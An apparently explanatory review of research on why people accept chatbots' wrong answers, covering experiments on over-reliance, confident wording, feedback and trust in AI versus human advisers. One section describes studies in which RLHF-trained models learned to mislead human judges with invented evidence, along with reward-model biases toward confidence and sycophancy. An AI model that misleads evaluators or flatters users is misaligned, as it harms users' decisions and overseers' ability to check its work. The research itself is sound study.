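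If a wrong admission price planted in the chatbot's answer appears in a user's itinerary, it almost certainly came from the chatbot, because few people would invent the same wrong price. The number of planted errors in an itinerary is an imperfect measure of over-reliance, though, because people who write short itineraries tend to include fewer errors even if they checked nothing.

The researchers used a program to group stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds by similar behaviour, then looked for groups associated with high or low over-reliance scores. In the trip task, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before doing anything else. In the quiz, people with low over-reliance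 read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items themselves, while others went back to the chatbot for each item. When summarising, people with high over-reliance moved large blocks of text, while those with low over-reliance corrected particular words.

The fifth pattern, the most relevant to scepticism, appeared in nine people who paused for a long time during the quiz, then typed and retyped a question to the chatbot. Some had noticed a possible error, and one asked about an item that seemed to need air on the moon. But they took their doubts to the chatbot, which had instructions to defend its false ranking, and they had high over-reliance scores. One wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with it, "and it convinced me". A study that measured only scepticism might have counted these people as successes.

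These patterns are correlations. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and haste alone could explain much of the copying. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who will over-rely, so the evidence doesn't support an employer using copying and pasting as a test of carelessness.

### What conversation logs can show

Laboratory participants know they are being studied. Records of real conversations avoid some of that artificiality, and far more of them are available. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers from two public collections, each with the user's next message. In 368,644 cases, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that somebody could check. A language model sorted these replies by whether they accepted the answer, asked for support or confirmation, or disputed it.

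Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these replies. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth did so in about 71% or more of them. Conversations seeking technical help were in that tenth more often than those seeking help with writing.

The chatbots' answers often sounded better supported than they were. An automatic search found phrases that appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the answers, while only 1.33% gave a web address. In a small check, about a third of the flagged phrases were not real appeals to authority. Correcting for this would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, still about 16 times the share of answers with a web address. However, the records contain only what the platforms exported, and users may have seen links that the export left out.

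A reply such as "Are you sure?" counts towards the 28.7%, though it only expresses doubt to the same chatbot and doesn't check anything. Someone who telephoned the shop and then carried on with the conversation would count as accepting the answer. The logs don't record clicks on sources, searches elsewhere or users' private thoughts, so the 28.7% isn't the share of people who verify answers. The other 71.3% isn't a measure of over-reliance either, because the logs don't show whether the answers were right, and accepting most of them may have been reasonable.

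The sample also leaves out final answers, because nobody replied to them, and people usually stop typing once they have what they want. If the bookshop customer asked one question, read the answer and set off for the shop, the log would miss the most important part, which is that they acted on the answer. The conversations also come from people who shared them or agreed to be recorded, who may not be typical. Logs like these are best for studying what users do within the conversation, such as whether they ask for evidence more often when sources are shown in a new way.

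### The model's score and the user's score

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) examined whether testing a model alone is enough, since there might be little to over-rely on if it nearly always got the answer right. In the study, 1,298 British adults each read a description of a medical problem, named conditions that might explain it and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

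The models alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the full descriptions. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group.

Part of the loss came from users' first messages, which left out important details in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Users supplied more details later in only seven of those 16. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66–73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the full description. Users then left some of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. About 34% of the conditions the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of those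 in users' final answers, so users were only slightly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones.

Not all of this is over-reliance. Leaving out a correct suggestion is under-reliance, and leaving out a symptom is neither. But it shows that putting a model's benchmark accuracy into the formula above can give a wrong result, because a has to be the model's accuracy on what users actually type.

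Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without real users could have predicted the result. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, scored better than real users, and their scores only weakly predicted those of real users. The three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, but measuring how much that helps would take another trial with real users.

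### Pitfalls

Researchers choose the error rate in most of these experiments, so the results don't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary use. Someone who follows 79.8% of wrong answers will act on about 24 errors in every 100 answers if the chatbot is wrong 30% of the time, but on fewer than two if it is wrong 2% of the time. Participants may also become more careful when errors are frequent, particularly if they find out after each question whether they were right, as Pak and colleagues' students did. The errors are also artificial. A real chatbot might make less plausible mistakes than Fabbroni, or back down when challenged, which Liu and colleagues had told their chatbot not to do.

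Satisfaction ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people shopping for a car found a chatbot-style search more satisfying even when it led them to worse decisions. Trust ratings can also mislead. The students in Pak and colleagues' study gave the polite and the neutral chatbot similar trust ratings, but they followed the neutral one's wrong answers considerably more often.

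Without a baseline, a chatbot can look helpful or harmful when it is neither. If Bean and colleagues had had no control group, they could not have told whether chatbot users scored low because of the chatbots or because the questions were hard. A baseline also shows how many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer without seeing it. Pak and colleagues' students got 61% of the questions wrong without AI. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 20% of their answers would have matched the chatbot's false one by chance. That is far below the 83% who chose it after reading the neutral chatbot's answer, so most of them must have got it from the chatbot. On an easier question with one tempting wrong option, the gap could be much smaller.

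## Why people accept a confident answer

Measuring how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers doesn't show why they accept them. Experiments can separate the possible reasons by changing one thing at a time, such as the length of the answer or the reward for being right, but most so far have changed several things together.

### Puzzles that people could have checked

Shaw and Nave registered their hypotheses in advance and tested 1,372 people across three experiments. Their follow rates come from the first, in which participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Every question in that test has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

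In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People with access to the chatbot opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. They got 71.0% right on puzzles where its answer was right and 31.5% where it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They were also more confident, with an average rating of 77% compared with 65%, and their confidence was not noticeably lower when the chatbot was wrong more often.

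Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people use a tool but keep thinking for themselves. Across their three experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all the followed answers as surrender, but the answers alone don't show how much people thought. Some may have considered the puzzle carefully and found the chatbot's explanation convincing.

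The follow rate also overstates the chatbot's influence because the puzzles have tempting wrong answers. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, probably often with the same answer the chatbot gave, so many who "followed" it would have made that mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, though it understates the effect on people who opened the chat.

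The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Participants with the time limit followed about as many wrong answers as those without it (72.3% against 74.6%), but fewer right ones (67.4% against 80.3%). Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was therefore lower, at slightly below zero against about 0.2, although the difference was not statistically significant. Right answers still helped a great deal under time pressure. People who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles where it was right, but only 12.1% of those where it was wrong. On one puzzle that everyone had to solve unaided, 32.6% of people with the time limit succeeded.

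Payment and feedback together made people more discerning. In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed slightly more of the right ones. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, with little difference in their overall tendency to accept answers (bias). The experiment cannot separate the effects of the money and the feedback. Feedback alone could have helped by revealing that the chatbot was sometimes wrong, which users often don't find out in ordinary life.

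Even people who received payment and feedback did worse when the chatbot gave a wrong answer. They solved 45.5% of puzzles in that case, compared with 64.2% without the chatbot. People who received neither payment nor feedback solved 30.7% and 42.4%, respectively. The drop was larger for the motivated group, at about 19 percentage points compared with 12, because they were much better at solving puzzles alone.

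The people who best resisted the chatbot's wrong answers tended to do well on a two-minute reasoning test and to report less trust in AI. In the first experiment, people who said they enjoyed hard thinking opened the chat less often, but they were not clearly better at rejecting a wrong answer once they had seen it. In the second experiment, only trust predicted who followed the chatbot. But participants rated their trust after doing the puzzles, so using the chatbot may have affected their ratings. Some people avoided being misled by rarely or never asking the chatbot. In the second experiment, the 170 people who opened the chat at most once did about equally well whether its answers were right or wrong.

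Anyone who doubts the ten-cent answer can check it with simple arithmetic, since a ten-cent ball and a bat costing a dollar more come to $1.20. These experiments therefore mostly test whether people are willing to check. Many people could do better when they had a reason to try, since payment and feedback raised the score without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%. About a third still failed, so willingness isn't the whole explanation. The bookshop customer, however, could not have worked out what the shop could order just by thinking harder.

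### Questions that thinking cannot settle

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied a situation closer to the customer's. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, asking six questions about small visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Participants could leave a question blank or write "I don't know".

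In the film, Agatha wears a braid round her head. The chatbot said she had finger waves, loose waves or two braided buns, depending on which version participants saw. Details like this seldom appear in writing, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, usually made something up. It answered live in the first experiment, while in the others participants saw one of three recorded answers to each question. Participants could have looked for a picture from the film, but few people would do that for a survey with a base payment of 30 pence, and the researchers did not record whether anyone did.

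| Experiment | "I don't know" without chatbot | "I don't know" with chatbot | Right without chatbot | Right with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chatbot | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Confidence ratings, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence ratings, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| No confidence ratings, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Payment, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
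| Answer shown unasked, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Answer shown unasked, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People almost never answered "I don't know" when the chatbot was available. Across the three groups without payment that have scores, the average share of right answers fell from 27% to 9%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Some of the low ratings without the chatbot may have come from people who had just written "I don't know", but that can't explain much of the difference, because even if all of those ratings were zero, leaving them out would raise the average only to about 36.

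In the experiment without confidence ratings or payment, wrong answers rose from about 40% to 88% of all responses. About 30 points of that rise came from fewer "I don't know" responses, and about 17 from fewer right answers. Some people must therefore have given up an answer that they knew or would have guessed correctly.

Most participants seem to have copied the chatbot. Under the researchers' marking scheme, one of the chatbot's 18 recorded answers was acceptable (that a cartoon turtle was green) and another was partly right (a white football kit with blue trim). Someone who copied every answer would therefore score roughly 6–11%, depending on how much of the football answer they repeated. The groups without payment scored 7–11%.

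Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by saying "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When every question included a reminder of this rule, people consulted the chatbot on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and gave more right answers. They still got so many wrong that, under the rule, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about three cents for people without the chatbot. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with the chatbot still rated their confidence at 73.5, so by their own estimate most of their answers were worth giving.

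Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed such bad advice could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know the tool was unreliable on these questions. When the researchers tried newer models in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone used to models like these could reasonably prefer a chatbot's answer to no answer. The experiments show that people fail to recognise a kind of question the chatbot is likely to get wrong, but they don't show that each decision to follow it was careless. Nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the chatbot is usually right.

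### What people infer from the wording

A user who can't check the facts may still look for signs of doubt in the answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. The researchers measured a language model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each possible answer. Users don't normally see that probability, only the text that the model writes.

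The researchers collected answers to multiple-choice exam questions from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and answers to trivia questions from a small version of GPT-4o. They chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high. Each participant saw 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 59–60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75–78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out some of the information in those probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

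People also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because the models got only about 50–63% of them right, and participants may have had easier questions in mind from their own experience. But it doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long ones typically had 64–115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24–34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase about confidence. Participants gave much higher ratings when the wording was more confident. They also gave higher ratings to longer explanations.

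The longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people would rate the right one higher 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance. Longer explanations also contained more reasons, so people may have responded to the reasons rather than the length.

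Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They reused the ratings from their second experiment, keeping only those for which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In this subset, people's ratings followed the models' accuracy more closely, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

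But their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. A warning like this would have been more useful to the bookshop customer, who had a bookseller to ask.

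### How training can reward convincing answers

Developers may unintentionally train chatbots to sound surer than they should. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the answer they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. People who can't check the answers can only choose the one that looks right.

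Steyvers and colleagues say this may be why explanations sound more certain than the models' probabilities warrant. They also suggest a simpler reason, which is that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgment of a model's answers. They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. The readers accepted 46.7% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF, and 70.2% after RLHF with a reward model built from the public's choices between chatbot answers, although the model had become no more accurate. In a similar test with ten programming students, acceptance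 of faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The readers used the full three minutes before and after the model's training, so haste doesn't seem to explain why they accepted more wrong answers. The trained model contradicted itself less often and invented more believable evidence. In the programming task, its faulty code was harder to read but passed the students' simple tests.

The evidence against RLHF in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is weaker than it first looked. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that the model lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was never given the stories, so it had no basis for rewarding correct answers and could only favour convincing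 arguments.

Chandna and colleagues found that training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when they used full stories and a newer model, among other changes. They repeated only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that these experiments provide little evidence of how far that happens in ordinary training.

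The judges in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers, but from a model with unusually poor training. The result may be more relevant to questions that nobody involved can check, because the flaws in training left both the model and the reward model without the facts. A chatbot with no stock data and a rater working from home are in a similar position when the question is what a shop has in stock. Training can then reward only how an answer sounds. One flawed experiment doesn't establish that this affects commercial chatbots.

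Later research gives more direct evidence that reward models favour confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models tended to prefer answers with high confidence scores, even though researchers had assigned the scores at random. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), every reward model tested preferred blunt wrong answers to wrong answers that expressed uncertainty. When right answers expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy in recognising them also fell, by an average of 22.6%.

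Reward models can also favour longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward models gave longer answers higher scores regardless of quality. People tend to choose longer answers when they compare them, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) presents evidence that reward models can exaggerate such preferences, so training may produce wordier answers than people want.

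Training can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with false assumptions if raters prefer answers that accept what the user has assumed, according to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). For example, a customer who asks which shop can get a certain book has assumed that some shop can. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an extreme example of agreement from April 2025, when an update led GPT-4o to praise a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

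Most of this evidence concerns reward models, the programs that score answers during training. Developers also use other kinds of training, including some that reward correct answers directly, so a bias in a reward model may not persist in the finished chatbot.

### Which causes experiments have isolated

The best evidence is for the effect of confident wording. Steyvers and colleagues showed different people the same answer with different expressions of confidence, and their ratings of how likely it was to be right differed. The evidence that longer explanations raise these ratings is nearly as good, although the extra reasons they contain may account for some of the effect. The researchers didn't show that confident or longer wording made people act on more wrong answers.

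Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments showed that the effort of checking also matters, at least when checking is possible. Shaw and Nave got results that fit this, but they varied the time available and the reward for being right, not the effort of checking. Effort can't explain everything, because Wen and colleagues' readers accepted more wrong answers without spending less time on them.

Marcoccia and colleagues isolated the effect of having an answer available by randomly assigning access to the chatbot. Participants with access said "I don't know" less often, and the drop was about as large when the chatbot's answer appeared unasked as when they had to request it. Advice can therefore displace people's doubt even when they don't ask for it. Participants may have trusted the AI, seen less risk in giving an answer once they had one, or found its fluent wording convincing. The experiments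 don't separate these explanations, because everyone who saw the chatbot's answer was exposed to all three influences.

None of these experiments isolated fluency. A good test would give people the same false claim in smooth and in clumsy prose, with the same length, reasons and expressed confidence. Wen and colleagues' trained model wrote more persuasively than the untrained one, but its arguments and evidence also differed. Fluency may well matter, but the bookshop customer might have believed even a one-word answer because he or she thought the AI was smarter than the staff.

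## Why experience and other people do not correct the trust

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, on how people's reliance on an AI adviser changes as they use it. People learned which advisers to believe if they found out after each answer whether it was right, but hardly at all if they didn't. The bookshop customer also had a bookseller's advice, and the evidence on when people prefer a machine's advice to a person's is more mixed.

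### Learning whether to believe an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe moves a rock from the canoe into the pool. (It falls.) Students in a trial run got only 47% of the questions right.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes per question, and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was the language model GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation it always argued against the participant's answer, so the researchers could count how many people switched answers.

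The 123 students in the first experiment saw the right answer after each conversation, and the 128 in the second did not. In both, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the adviser was right about it roughly half the time. The third experiment assigned feedback at random. Its last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong. The table shows the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the last conversation.

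| Last question | Feedback? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure, and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure, and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row was as convincing as one that had been right four times; the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. With feedback, people followed the adviser with the good record much more often.

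With feedback, 67% of participants gave up a right answer they had felt sure of because an adviser with a clean record told them to. Without feedback, 38% did. Feedback taught people about the adviser's record but did not help them with the answer in front of them.

Feedback also only partly reduced reliance on the adviser that was never right. People who had watched it fail four times still followed it 61% of the time when they were unsure. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. On a question with two options, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other option, but few seem to have done so. They rated this adviser's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so their trust had fallen further than their reliance.

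People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% of the time if it was wrong. In the second experiment, participants estimated that the adviser that was never right had made more mistakes than the one that was always right, yet they followed both equally in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

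Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer. They followed it less often than people who had a conversation, but the adviser's record made a similar difference: 25% against 6% with feedback, and 19% against 16% without. So what people learn from feedback doesn't seem to depend on rapport built in conversation.

### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues concluded that trust in the adviser starts high and falls only when people see evidence of error. They had expected people to distrust it at first and trust it more as it proved reliable. In the first experiment, the adviser that was never right persuaded 56% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The second experiment found no systematic change from one conversation to the next when participants got no feedback.

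The claim that trust is never gained is a little too strong. In the fourth experiment, an AI adviser with a clean record persuaded 83% of people in the first conversation and 90% in the last, a rise that could be due to chance. But the adviser argued for the correct answer in most of the first conversations and only half of the last ones, which would hide an increase in trust. A fairer comparison, which the researchers added afterwards, shows a rise from 74% to 90%. A good record probably does increase trust, but trust starts so high that it can't rise much further.

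High initial trust matters most when users never learn whether an answer was right. Someone who believes a chatbot's claim that a shop has a book will find out at the shop, but someone who believes that the shop has closed will stay home and not find out, as probably happened with other customers of the Viridian Bookshop. Users therefore discover wrong answers that send them somewhere more often than wrong answers that keep them away, so their experience can make a chatbot look more reliable than it is. In legal matters, the outcome may take months, and a bad one can have many causes. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) found that most of the Reddit users it studied did not report checking a chatbot's legal advice before acting on it, though some may have checked without mentioning it.

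People don't always lose trust in a chatbot when they know it has made errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that experiencing hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant loss. Unchanged trust may be reasonable for someone who already expected mistakes, and only 3% expressed unrestricted trust in the first place. Participants were also reporting their own attitudes, and the experiments above suggest that people's attitudes can differ from what they do.

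The experiments of Jones and colleagues differ greatly from ordinary use. The first three used students at one American university, who were not paid for accuracy and had only five short conversations in one sitting. Shaw and Nave's participants got better at rejecting wrong answers when they had both payment and feedback. Jones and colleagues also told their model, GPT-4.5, to persuade people of an assigned answer and allowed it to lie, whereas a shopper's chatbot usually makes mistakes by accident. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5.

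The two-option format may also have made bad advice harder to spot, because a wrong answer to a two-option question seldom looks absurd. In an older experiment on the dates of historical events, people could tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, perhaps because a date centuries off does look absurd. But whether a shop can get a book is also a question with two possible answers, so the format fits the bookshop case better than it fits most questions people ask chatbots.

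### AI advisers against human ones

In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online discussed their questions with either GPT-5, a newer model, or another participant, and everyone got feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human adviser 65% of the time. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed with the participant, the AI persuaded 83% of participants and the human persuaded 50%.

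A good record also helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. In the last conversation, the AI persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants estimated that the human and AI advisers with clean records had made errors about equally often, but a clean record raised reliability ratings only for the AI.

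This result may not apply to a bookseller's clerk with a stock screen, because the human advisers in the experiment were ordinary participants with no special knowledge. They argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned, which was the opposite of their own first answer 48% of the time. Even when defending a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". The AI's messages were also about four times as long. The experiment shows that GPT-5 argues better than a lay person with an assigned side, but it did not test advisers who had looked at evidence the AI lacked.

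The study is also a poor test of what people think of human advice, because about half of the participants who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI. Nearly all of those who talked to an AI recognised it.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. Those with an adviser knew which kind they had. People advised by ChatGPT rated their adviser as much more trustworthy than people advised by a human did. In a random pair with one person from each group, the ChatGPT user would give the higher rating about three times in four. Yet average donations were £25.80 with ChatGPT, £28.30 with a human and £30.40 with no advice, and the differences could be due to chance.

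The study found higher trust without a clear difference in behaviour, but this doesn't show that people resisted the AI's advice. When human and AI advisers proposed an amount, both suggested about £36 on average, so the two groups had little reason to act differently. ChatGPT also endorsed what people already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. And the study couldn't measure over-reliance, because a donation has no right answer.

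The best evidence comparing chatbots with real experts comes from law. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared British lawyers' and ChatGPT's answers to the same 18 questions on traffic, planning and property. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. They preferred ChatGPT's answers, by 7.23 to 6.74, when they didn't know who had written them, and a second group gave a similar result. When participants knew the source, the ratings were 7.42 for ChatGPT and 7.30 for the lawyers, which is no reliable difference.

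So a lawyer's name seems to have made up for the less appealing text, but it didn't put the lawyer ahead of ChatGPT. The researchers did not score the answers for accuracy, so they could not tell whether people preferred the worse advice. The choice could matter. When asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence, ChatGPT recommended complying. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission and can be of any material, except in places such as conservation areas.

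### Distrust of people and signs of superior reasoning

Some people may turn to AI because they distrust the human alternatives. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this deferred trust. They asked 55 Colombian students whether they would consult an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations, from wanting to know when the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge. Students who had expressed less trust in the human advisers chose the chatbot more often.

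The idea fits library patrons who suspect librarians of hiding books, but the evidence for it is thin. The study was small and exploratory, and participants received no advice. The task itself may have produced part of the result, since students who avoided priests, adults and peers could only choose machines. Adults were still the most popular choice, at 35% against 28% for the chatbot. The chatbot led on factual questions, and a question about the bookshop's stock sounds like a factual one that suits a machine, even when the machine has no access to the answer.

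Many chatbots now display reasoning steps, or a summary of them, before they answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display makes a program look as if it thinks, and so as if it could do the user's thinking. People then defer to it if they also believe it is superior to them.

At that point, Lack and colleagues argue, people let the answer replace their own judgement instead of treating it as one piece of evidence among several. They cite a study in which clinicians saw AI explanations that contradicted known medical facts. Some concluded that "the model must know something I don't". A customer who thinks this way could decide that a bookseller who contradicts the AI is ignorant. Lack and colleagues also warn against inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. The customer reasoned similarly that the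 AI was smarter and therefore right about the book. But the paper reports no experiment of its own, and nobody knows whether the customer saw any of the AI's reasoning.

### Evidence that people distrust AI

Older research found the opposite problem. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict how well business students would do, or how American states ranked by number of air passengers. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Some had first seen earlier forecasts from the model, the human or both, along with the true results.

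The model outperformed the human in all five studies. In the first, choosing it would have earned people an average of $1.78, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human, and this under-reliance cost them money. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

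Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) called the reverse tendency "algorithm appreciation", meaning that people follow advice more readily when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Studies of labels on AI text don't show which tendency prevails. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 142 people health information written by either a language model or human professionals, and labelled it as AI or human regardless of who had written it. People trusted the model's text more, but they trusted any text less when it was labelled as AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) plots data from an earlier experiment in which people revised their beliefs by similar amounts whether the advice was labelled as human or AI.

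People sometimes rate other writing above AI text. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of ten measures and found it easier to read.

People do not always ignore correction. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot gave people a false belief. When a web page or a second, expert chatbot corrected that belief, the first chatbot lost credibility. The first chatbot corrected the belief just as well by admitting the error itself, and it kept its credibility. The experiment suggests that outside correction can work, but neither outside source was a person.

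### Why the findings differ

Whether people could see the errors explains much of the conflict. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants who compared the model's forecasts with the true results lost confidence in it, while those who had not seen it perform had more confidence in it than in the human. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern, with trust starting high and falling after visible mistakes.

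In both cases, the machine's record also mattered more than the person's. The AI adviser benefited when the researchers gave it a perfect record. The statistical model could not have one, because forecasts of a student's success are almost never exactly right. Its forecasts were off by an average of more than 20 places out of 100.

An answer's label and its text can also have opposite effects on trust. A fluent, detailed answer may convince people who would have rated it lower if it were labeled as AI, and a professional's name can make people trust a plainer answer more. In a real dispute people see both the label and the text, and the effect depends on what they think of AI and of the profession. The customer saw the AI label as a reason to trust the answer. The person's expertise also matters. A lawyer's advice carried about as much weight as ChatGPT's, while a random participant's carried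 less. However, none of these studies tested a disagreement between a chatbot and someone who could look up the answer.

### Looking at the shelf

The bookshop customer could have had feedback. A look at the shelf would have mostly answered whether the shop had a copy, and the customer could have watched the bookseller search the suppliers' lists to see whether the shop could order one.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why seeing the result could do more to correct trust than hearing it. Suppose the customer thinks there is an 80% chance that the chatbot has good information about the shop, and that it is right 90% of the time if it does and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The customer also thinks the bookseller is right only 60% of the time, whatever the chatbot's answer.

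| What the customer learns | Customer's belief that the chatbot has good information |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| The bookseller contradicts the chatbot | 77% |
| The customer sees for certain that the chatbot was wrong | 44% |
| The same happens with a second book | 14% |

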